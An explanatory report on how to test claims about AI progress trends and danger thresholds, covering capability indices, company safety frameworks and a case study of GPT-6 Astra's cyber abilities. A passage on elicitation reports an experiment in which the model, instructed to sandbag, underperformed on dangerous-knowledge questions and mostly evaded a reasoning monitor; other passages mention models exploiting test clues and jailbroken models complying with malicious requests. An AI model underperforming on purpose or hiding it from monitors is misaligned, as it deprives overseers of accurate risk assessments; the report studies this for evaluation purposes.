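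These ratings describe what a tool might contribute when a skilled person uses it. Most such tools need a user who can frame the right question, judge the output and do the laboratory work, so they offer little to a novice and more to an expert. A language model may instead help a novice with the parts an expert already knows. It may also make the specialised tools easier to use, in which case testing each separately would understate what they can do together.

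### Language models and expert virologists

General-purpose models overtook specialists early in laboratory virology. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting, Medeiros et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many with images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts on the questions each had been given.

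On this test, o3 was far ahead of most human specialists, but it was not exceptional among models. It scored 147 on Epoch's general index in April 2025, about a point above the trend line for reasoning models. These are separate comparisons, and the public is often more surprised by a model beating experts than by how it compares with other models.

o3 beat the virologists in 2025, but that didn't mean it had crossed a threshold, and OpenAI rated it below High in biology. The gap between models and experts has widened since. By December 2025, AISI was reporting that the best models were up to 90% better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. The wider gap also makes the comparison less useful for judging a new release, because a late-2026 model that beats the virologists is only repeating what o3 did.

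### Models behind the frontier

A model can also be newly dangerous without leading in any field. After the best models pass a threshold, weaker models usually approach it too. By then, their general scores look ordinary or even poor compared with those of the new leaders.

One skill can run ahead of general ability within a single company's product range. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so even Luna needed safeguards for the same categories of harm as Sol.

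The delay is more worrying when a later model is downloadable, because its developer can't withdraw it or monitor what users do with their copies. With the lag of four to eight months that AISI cites for 2025, a downloadable model would match Astra's general score of 166 between January and May 2027. If Epoch's trend continued, the trend line would be between about 170 and 175 by then, four to nine points above the model's score, so a headline describing its general ability as behind the trend would be fair. A downloadable model could match Astra at hacking earlier or later than that, depending on how much its developer had invested in that skill.

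Safeguards on downloadable models can be much weaker. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models this way. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. Anyone who downloads a model can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. The risk from a given ability may therefore rise more when a later model with weak safeguards gains it than when the first model did.

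Definitions of "frontier" can leave these models out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. This is a sensible way to direct scarce auditors to the models most likely to do something new, but an ability that was dangerous at the frontier becomes less dangerous with time only if defences improve.

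### What general indices and compute cut-offs miss

Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index "despite being very capable within their domain". A domain index, such as the cybersecurity one used for Claude Mythos Preview, corrects for this where enough good tests exist. Such an index is harder to build in biology, where many of the relevant tests are secret or slow.

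Regulators often use a different shortcut, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26. A developer can estimate this total before training starts, when there is no model to benchmark. Ruan and colleagues also found that, within a model family, general ability rises steadily with the logarithm of training computation.

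The link between computation and ability is looser between model families than within them, because some developers get much more ability from the same computation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that predictions based on benchmark scores have been more accurate than those based on computation or model size. A computation cut-off that catches every dangerous model from an inefficient developer could miss an equally capable one from an efficient developer, and better training methods make such misses more likely each year.

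A general computation threshold is set in the wrong place for narrow models. Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute released for download in February 2025, took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations to train, a fifth of the European threshold. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, but no computation limit required them to. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took account of this difference by setting a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 exceeded the lower threshold about twentyfold, but President Trump had revoked the order a month before the model came out.

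## Testing a claim about the trend

No general trend line applies to a narrow model like Evo 2. For a general-purpose model, anyone can test a trend claim with published scores and some arithmetic. The tester chooses a measure, picks the models and the period to compare, and fits a line. The tester then calculates a prediction interval, the range in which the next model would probably score if the pace hadn't changed, and reports how far the new model is from the line, in points and in months. Each choice can change the result, so it is best to make them all before seeing the new score.

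### The measure

A general index outlasts any single benchmark, but it is harder to explain, and readers have to trust the statistics behind it. Those behind the ECI are simple enough to check. Epoch AI compares them to chess ratings, which can place players and puzzles on the same scale. Each AI model has an ability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects them:

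expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
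|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Under the formula, a model's ability must rise by 2.77/α points for its score to go from 20% to 80%. That is about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI is better at separating models of similar ability. But the frontier advances 14 points a year, so it crosses ARC-AGI's useful range in about a year, compared with two and a half years for WeirdML.

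The formula also shows why a saturated benchmark is uninformative. Around 50%, one more percentage point on ARC-AGI corresponds to 0.2 points of ability. Going from 97% to 98% corresponds to two points of ability, or almost two months of progress, and a couple of lucky answers could produce that gain. Scores are less noisy near the ceiling, and Epoch's statistics account for this, but it only partly compensates. By Epoch's formulas, a score of 98% gives an estimate of a model's ability that is 3.6 times less precise than a score of 50% does.

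Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the current totals at 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The models don't all have to take the same tests, because overlapping results link the tests. But each model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which assumes that a score rises roughly in line with ability unless the benchmark is far too easy or too hard.

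Epoch fits its index without using release dates or training computation, so nothing in the method forces scores to rise steadily over time. The straight line that the record scores follow is therefore a finding about the models, not a product of the method.

The index has weaknesses that more data won't fully fix. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and may publish only flattering results, so it also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. Usefulness and danger may not rise in proportion to the score, even though a 10-point gain in theory means the same anywhere on the scale.

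### The models, the period and the line

Epoch's line runs only through record-holders, which is right for a claim about the frontier but wrong for one about a single company or downloadable models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 155.2 in August 2026, when Epoch's line was at 164.5. The line had passed 155.2 in December 2025, so DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier. We would need a line through DeepSeek's own models, not just this gap, to tell whether the company was speeding up or slowing down.

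A model can set a record and still be behind the trend. In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 150.3, beating GPT-5 by 0.3 points. The trend line had already reached 152.4, so the new record was almost two months behind the trend. A headline about a "new record" would have been true but given the wrong impression of the pace.

Fitting a trend over a longer period includes more models, but a shorter period is more likely to reflect the current pace. Epoch starts its current line in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and fits it to 13 record-setting models. A straight line suits these scores and requires estimating only two numbers. With 13 points, a more flexible curve could easily fit random variation in the data and then give badly wrong predictions when extended.

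### The prediction interval

New models' scores scatter around even a perfect trend line, so a gap between a score and the line is only surprising if it's larger than the usual scatter. To estimate the range of expected scores, Epoch AI first refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores, which shows how uncertain the line is. For each version, it then adds the typical distance of individual models from the line. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the combined results.

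Without the second step, the band would be much narrower and would show only where the average probably lies. Many ordinary models would fall outside it and look like breakthroughs or disappointments.

Epoch's interval is wide. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, it ran from 3.3 points below the trend line to 5.5 above, so a record-holding model had to be almost five months ahead of schedule, or almost three months behind, before its score counted as evidence that the pace had changed. A smaller gap may reflect a real change, but one model's score isn't enough to establish it.

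This also limits how soon anyone could detect a change. If progress had doubled to 28 points a year on the day of Astra's launch, and the records had been exactly on the line until then, the new records would have needed about six months to get above the interval, because it widens as it extends into the future.

### Points and months

The conversion to months is simple:

months ahead = 12 × (score − predicted score) ÷ points per year

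For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and Epoch's newsletter of 11 November gave it a record score of 174, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. The two releases were 67 days apart. At 14 points a year, the frontier would normally rise by 2.6 points in that time, but it rose by 5. The extra 2.4 points equal about two months of progress at that rate, so a forecaster starting from Astra would have expected a score of 174 about two months later.

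A forecaster starting from Epoch's line would get a different answer. The line predicted 167.9 for 9 November, so Fable 5.2 was more than six points, or about five months, ahead of it. The answers differ because Astra's score of 169 was well above the line. In September, though, Lee had put Astra at 166, less than a point above the line, and the score rose three points in two months even though the model hadn't changed.

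Epoch's scores change because Epoch fits all the data together. When a new model takes a test, the result affects the estimates of that test's difficulty and slope, and therefore the estimated ability of every other model that took it. Newly released models also tend to have few results, so each additional result can change their scores a lot.

The scale can also stretch, because Epoch places every model relative to two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150). If new results suggested that these two were 10% closer in ability than Epoch had thought, a model at 166 would move to 167.8, although its estimated ability hadn't changed, and the yearly rate would rise from 14 to about 15.6 points. It is therefore useful to report the distance in months as well as points, since the months would stay the same when the distance in points and the yearly rate grew by the same proportion.

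Epoch drew its line from data downloaded on 1 September, so comparing it with a November score mixes two versions of the index. The last row of the table gives a rough correction, which assumes that the whole line moved up three points, as Astra did.

| Starting point for the forecast | Predicted score, 9 November | Fable 5.2's lead in points | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's November score plus usual progress | 171.6 | 2.4 | 2 |
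| September line | 167.9 | 6.1 | 5 |
| September line, raised by 3 points | 170.9 | 3.1 | 3 |

All three rows put Fable 5.2 ahead of schedule, but it is less clear whether it is further ahead than normal scatter would explain. The upper end of the September interval was 173.9 on the release date, almost the same as the model's score. If the interval also moved up by three points, Fable 5.2 was well inside it. Refitting the line would settle the question. Until then, the most we can say is that Fable 5.2 was ahead of the trend line but perhaps within the usual range.

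Each score is also uncertain. In Epoch's September data, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans five and a half months of usual progress, more than twice the two-month lead in the first row of the table. Fable 5's central score was half a point above the trend line, but the model could plausibly have been anywhere from two months behind the trend to three months ahead.

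### When the tests change

A change to an index can alter how two models compare within days. At launch, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gave the model 61 on version 4.1.1 of the firm's Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.9. Six days later, on 9 September, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 53 and put it six points ahead of Sol. Astra's score had fallen by about 8 points and Sol's by about 14 because the firm had changed the index, not because either model had become worse.

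Artificial Analysis didn't list the changes in its announcement, but its results suggest what they were. Version 4.1.1 combined nine tests, including the saturated GPQA Diamond and version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. In the new results, Astra scored 59% and Sol 40% on version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench. The announcement also reports that Astra beat Sol on three tests that weren't among the nine, one each on long office projects, business workflows and reasoning about professional documents.

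A few replacements like these would be enough to explain the new gap. If nine tests counted equally, swapping a test on which the models tied for one that Astra led by 19 points would add about two points to Astra's overall lead.

Replacing saturated tests is good practice, and the new version probably separates the strongest models better. But it gives more weight to the kinds of work on which Astra had improved, so part of the six-point gap comes from the choice of what to measure. Epoch's index offers a check from outside the firm. Lee put Astra four points above Sol, about twice the usual gain for the eight weeks between them. Sol was two points below Epoch's line when it came out, so most of the extra gain brought OpenAI back to the line.

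Scores from different versions of an index can't form a trend. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9. In September, its successor, Fable 5.1, got 53 on a new version of the index. Someone who charted both scores together would conclude that Anthropic's models had got much worse over the summer. To continue the series, the firm would have to rescore the older models on the new version. Epoch avoids this problem by treating a revised test as a new one. It lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, separately, so lower scores on a harder version don't look like a loss of ability.

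### One company's trend and everyone's

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored above the trend line of the company's earlier models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card, describes this version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, with few links to Epoch's public data. Anthropic's scores are therefore not interchangeable with Epoch's.

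The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale and compared them with those of other companies. According to Mowshowitz, Naam agreed that Mythos broke the trend for Claude models but found no acceleration across the industry. Claude models had consistently scored well below OpenAI's, and Mythos moved Anthropic narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that the analysis was meaningful. The analysis has an obvious weakness, because converting scores between two indices with so few tests in common is very uncertain.

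Epoch's September data don't include a general score for Mythos Preview, but they still allow a test of Naam's broader claim without any conversion. The table compares Anthropic's largest public models with the line for all companies. Claude Fable 5 was the first public model of the Mythos class.

| Model | Release | Score | Epoch's line | Months from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | 147.1 | −3.5 |
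| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | −3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 159.9 | −3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 161.5 | −3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |

The Opus models' scores rose at about the same pace as the frontier but stayed two to four months behind it. Fable 5 came out 12 days after Opus 4.8 and scored almost five points higher, which is about four months of progress. Fable 5 is within two weeks of the trend line for record-holders from all companies, but it is a dramatic break on a chart of Claude models alone.

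This supports Naam's claim about the industry's pace, though Mythos Preview may have been somewhat further ahead. It appears to be about eight points above Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's chart. The same gap on Epoch's scale would put it near 163, which is three months ahead of the trend line in April but still inside the prediction interval. That estimate relies on the same doubtful conversion as Naam's.

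Mowshowitz accepts that comparing models across companies is informative, but he thinks the right trend compares Claude models with earlier Claude models. He argues that Mythos probably has the same relative weaknesses on these benchmarks as its predecessors. If it no longer scores below its rivals, something has changed, and forecasters should expect more from Anthropic's next models. He adds that Mythos is larger than Opus, so it should score above a trend line drawn through smaller models. On that view, the real change was that Anthropic learned to use a bigger model well. Anthropic credits human research for the gain.

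His argument is good for forecasting Anthropic's progress. Anyone who extrapolated from the Opus models would have underestimated both Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. But it doesn't show that AI in general sped up in April, because a company's models can improve suddenly when it catches up with the frontier. Anthropic's models could have improved faster than before while the frontier moved at its usual pace, so readers told only that "Mythos broke the trend" can't tell which trend is meant.

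### When the line already includes the change

Readers can also miss a change of pace if the trend line starts after it. OpenAI's o1 was only 1.6 points, or about six weeks, ahead of Epoch's line for reasoning models, but more than eight points ahead of the older line. Later models that keep up the new pace will also look ordinary, because being "on trend" in 2026 means progressing at more than twice the 2023 rate.

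Drawing one straight line across the whole period creates a different error. A line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 rises by about 11 points a year and reaches 143 in September 2024. That month o1-mini, the first reasoning model to hold the record, scored 136.6. Measured against the line, progress looks more than six points behind at the point when it sped up.

Epoch's solution is to fit separate lines before and after the change, which requires choosing where to divide the data. Epoch divides it by type of model, treating every model up to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, except for seven named models, and every later model as reasoning. The two groups overlap by several months, so dividing by date alone would have given somewhat different slopes.

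The choice of where to start the new slope matters even more when few models follow the break, because a single exceptional model at the end of a series can produce almost any slope. Anthropic estimated how much its own trend had steepened with Mythos Preview. The new pace was 1.86 times as fast as the old one if the new slope started at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it started at Opus 4.6, though the second slope covered only two months. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, was back on the old trend line.

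Refitting the trend line can also make a model that scores well above the trend look less exceptional, because adding its score to the data before testing it pulls the line up towards it. The fair test is to fit the line using only earlier models, record its prediction, and then compare the new score with that prediction. The forecaster should still rescore the earlier models on the current version of the index, so that a change in the index's scale isn't mistaken for a change in the pace of progress. With those two precautions, a run of models above the line is good evidence of acceleration, even if each one is inside the interval.

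### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the second measure that often appears in trend claims. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The unit is easier to grasp than an ECI point. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

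METR's steeply rising curve and Epoch's straight line can describe the same progress. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or about once every four months. So "AI is improving exponentially" and "AI is improving at a steady rate" may be the same claim about the trend in different units. Doublings are the natural unit for distance from METR's trend. A model with a horizon of 24 hours when the trend predicted 12 would be one doubling, or about four months, ahead.

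The measure has become less precise as models have improved, because METR has few tasks long enough to make the best models fail. Its first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours, a range of four doublings, or well over a year of progress. The measure also uses a 50% success rate, which is too low for much real work, and Ord's comparison of failure curves showed that the data poorly constrain the task lengths at which an agent would be reliable.

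A second measure is most useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. METR's tasks and many of Epoch's benchmarks both involve programming, so a model trained heavily on code could be ahead on both without being ahead in general. METR's data also could not confirm a lead as small as the two months by which Fable 5.2 beat a forecast based on Astra. At the usual pace, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 17 hours in two months, and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was wide enough to include both values.

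## Testing a claim that a danger threshold has been crossed

Epoch's and METR's measures show how capable a model is, but not whether it would help someone cause serious harm. To test that, an assessor first has to describe who might cause the harm and how, specify the level of ability that would make it materially easier, and choose a safe test to stand in for the dangerous task. The assessor then tries to get the model's best performance on the test, compares it with what people could do without the model, and asks experts to judge the results. A mistake at any stage can lead the assessor to overstate or understate the danger.

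### The threat model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three such scenarios in cybersecurity: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the international financial system.

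OpenAI's lower threshold in biology concerns novices. The company thinks one of their main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, including knowledge that experts rarely write down, so its tests concentrate on that skill. These tests would overstate the danger if the main obstacle were actually obtaining materials, because a model could then do well on every test without bringing the harm much closer. They would understate it if the model helped with a step that nobody tests. This second mistake is harder to catch because no test produces a worrying score. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies and found that most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

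### The companies' thresholds

The table paraphrases the current thresholds of OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Google's thresholds come from its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which groups biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

| Level | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets |
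| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering cycle of a threat without human help | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or attacks hardened targets in new ways from only a high-level goal |
| Google, tracked level | Helps actors with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm | None |
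| Google, critical level | Helps the same actors enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google's describes how much harm would follow. Many ordinary attacks could therefore add up to enough harm to reach Google's threshold without any of the new exploits that OpenAI's Critical level requires. A model that was very good at finding exploits might stay below Google's threshold if defenders could fix flaws fast enough.

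Anthropic's policy doesn't fit into the same table. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version tied levels of ability to required protections, called AI Safety Levels, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks at that time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a main section on Risk Reports, including their external review, and puts its notes on the AI Safety Levels in an appendix. So a statement that a Claude model "reached a level" in 2025 can't be compared directly with a finding in a 2026 risk report.

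Google also runs "early-warning evaluations", which measure how close a model is to a critical level. Each critical level has an alert threshold, which is meant to be triggered if a model might reach that level before Google's next full assessment. Google then studies the model more closely and prepares a response, which may be to move the alert threshold if the danger still looks distant. A model that passes an alert threshold hasn't necessarily reached the critical level. The right distance between the two depends on a trend claim, because a margin that lasts six months would last only three if progress were twice as fast.

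Many of the words in these thresholds have no measurable meaning. OpenAI quantifies severe harm, but not "meaningful" help, "many" systems or the difference between "reasonably hardened" and "hardened". Google refers to "sufficient" uplift and "material" risk, and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because the frameworks often use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without conditions that anyone could check.

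A company could make the threshold checkable by committing in advance to call a model Critical if it broke into at least five of ten named products, in their current release with default protections, within 48 hours each and without help. The list would need regular updating, and a model just short of the threshold could still be very dangerous. But outsiders would know what a verdict meant, and the company couldn't change the meaning after seeing the results.

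### Proxy tests

Nobody can test directly whether a model helps people make biological weapons, so assessors use safe tasks that require some of the same skills. OpenAI used four such tasks for its High threshold and set an "indicative threshold" for each, a score based on how well experts do.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
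| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four, but its score on the third was above the mark only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. That test has 60 questions, so the scores imply 38 right answers and 16 refusals. Under a stricter method that leaves out refusals, Astra got 38 of 44 questions right, or 86%, which is still above the mark unless the refused questions were harder.

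More seriously, all four tests measure written answers, so they probably overstate how much practical help the model gives a novice. They have also become less informative. OpenAI thinks two of them may be saturated and is considering retiring those two.

Tests can also contain clues that have nothing to do with the skill being tested. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI is now retiring, the model wasn't supposed to know how many of the five candidates in each question were correct. Some interim versions worked out from a label in the test environment that only one was. Another test that OpenAI is retiring scored the model's designs against a different model's predictions, so it could have rewarded copying that other model's mistakes.

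OpenAI tested for the Critical threshold in biology with four prediction tasks based on laboratory data, and Astra fell short of the required score on all of them. It came closest on a protein-engineering task, where the required score was 0.600 and it scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. The required scores are provisional. OpenAI set three of them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A rating of "below Critical" therefore depends on scores that those experts might well set differently next year.

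### Elicitation

A model may score low because the testers didn't bring out its full abilities. OpenAI tries to match what a capable attacker could achieve, so it tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It still treats every result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

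The model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none for either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged without being told to, though the test isn't evidence that Astra does this.

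Both problems make a model look safer than it is. A well-equipped test can make it look more dangerous than it is if the threat model involves an attacker with few resources. In its expert-led cyber tests, OpenAI gave Astra the target's source code and up to 64 subagents, or copies of the model working in parallel. That is a fair test of what a well-funded group could do, but a lone amateur might get much less from the same model.

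### Comparison with existing resources

Uplift depends on what people had before they got the model. For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI uses a baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. CSIS recommends comparing a model with the tools an actor already has, which include other companies' models. A new model that only matched one people could already download could cross a threshold based on the first two baselines while adding almost nothing relative to the third.

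A current baseline is right for estimating how much one more release adds to the risk. But if assessors used only that baseline, each model might look like a small step beyond the last, so that none crossed a threshold even as the total help became very large. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it no longer reflects current conditions.

The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, provided that the participants resemble the actor in the threat model and researchers decide at random who gets the AI. The results are easy to misread, however. AISI found that AI gave people 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, which doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many succeeded. The practical importance of that increase depends heavily on how many would have succeeded without the AI. If 1% would have, the increase would raise the success rate to 4.5%. If 10% would have, it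 would rise to 34%, and if half would have, to 82%.

Small studies can also miss large effects. The laboratory trial that found no significant effect from mid-2025 models had 153 participants. If a trial of that size had two equal groups, and 10% of those without AI completed the task, AI would have to raise completion to about 27%, more than tripling the odds, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Volunteers may also be less persistent than real attackers, in which case the results would understate the danger. But a study that supplies equipment and materials removes obstacles that real attackers would face.

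### Expert judgement

After the testing, people still have to decide whether a danger threshold has been crossed. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. Passing an indicative threshold doesn't settle the question, because the company's framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This lets experts discount a test because it is flawed, but also because its result is inconvenient.

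OpenAI has a strong reason not to rate a model Critical, because under the 2025 framework it would have to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it also has a reason to give the rating, which would advertise how powerful the model is.

Some tests produce a result that nobody yet knows how to judge. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI had no indicative threshold for concern, so the simulation could inform the experts but had no pass or fail result. Two leading experts in pandemic science also tried to get dangerous new ideas out of a version of the model without refusals, and reported that it "shows weakness" at this. OpenAI reasonably kept the details secret because publishing them might be dangerous,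 so outsiders have to rely on the two experts' judgement.

### Three verdicts

An assessment can conclude that a model doesn't have an ability ("rule out"), that the evidence can't exclude it ("cannot rule out"), or that the model has it ("meets"). Unlike the other two, "cannot rule out" describes the evidence rather than the model, so it can be true of a model that turns out to be harmless.

If a model's true success rate on a task is p, the chance that it fails 30 independent tries in a row is (1 − p)^30, which drops to 5% when p is 9.5%. So after 30 straight failures, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about 10%. For larger numbers of tries, if all of them fail, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tries.

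Suppose an assessor decides in advance that a 1% success rate per try would be dangerous, perhaps because an attacker could try hundreds of times.

| Test result | 95% lower bound | 95% upper bound | Verdict on a 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 successes in 30 | 0% | 9.5% | Cannot rule out |
| 0 successes in 300 | 0% | 1.0% | Rule out, barely |
| 1 success in 30 | 0.2% | 15% | Cannot rule out |
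| 3 successes in 30 | 2.8% | 24% | Meets |

Failing 30 times is weak evidence that an ability is absent. At a success rate of 9.5%, an attacker who tried 30 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound is even weaker if the tries aren't independent. If the testers ran three tasks ten times each, and the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, they have learned about three tasks rather than 30. The upper bound on the share of such tasks that the model can do is then 63%, and more runs of the same three tasks wouldn't lower it.

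These figures also assume that the test is valid and draws out the model's full ability. Three hundred failures with poor tools don't rule out success with better ones. But one verified success proves that a model can do that task, however many times it failed first. It doesn't prove that the model can do it often or against other targets, and some thresholds require both.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

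OpenAI's verdict on its model Astra changed in less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the same verdict in more worried terms, mentioning "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed the model met the threshold, and credited the change to more evidence and additional evaluations.

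A model can qualify in either of two ways. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The model must do this without human help, with exploits from minor to severe, in "many hardened real-world critical systems." OpenAI's summary of Astra's abilities matches this description.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weak evidence that it has crossed a danger threshold. The benchmark consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, so the benchmark tests whether it can exploit flaws, not whether it can find them. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had learned about old flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered a different published one, and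 used that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the program much more often than Sol did and used far fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model produces). This makes memory an unlikely explanation for its skill. Twenty flaws in one engine are a narrow sample, but Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test. That result is closer to the threshold's wording than anything the test was designed to measure.

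The strongest evidence comes from the expert-led assessments. OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not suggest ideas or directions. In 29 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that escaped its sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The experts then discovered that the test version lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

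Those results satisfy most of the definition, since they involve real products, unknown flaws, working attacks and almost no human help. "Many" is harder to establish from two targets. An internal test of 22 software components adds some evidence, since Astra broke into ten of them and Sol into one, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. But OpenAI doesn't rely on those components as its main line of defence. It also withheld the names of the two main products while their makers fix the flaws, so outsiders can't judge how well protected those products were.

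*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of attacks on real software and devices, while Sol solved 34. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In one case, Astra took over part of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. With the sandbox on, as it ordinarily is, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it.

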